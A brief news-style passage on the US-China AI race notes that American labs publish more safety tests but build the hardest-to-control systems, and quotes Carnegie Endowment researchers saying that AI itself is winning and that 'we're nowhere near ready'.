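It would still matter which country leads if one were much more careful than the other. American companies publish more safety tests than Chinese ones, but they also build the strongest systems, which are the hardest to control. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment say officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race. Transformer quotes them as answering that AI itself is winning and that "we're nowhere near ready".
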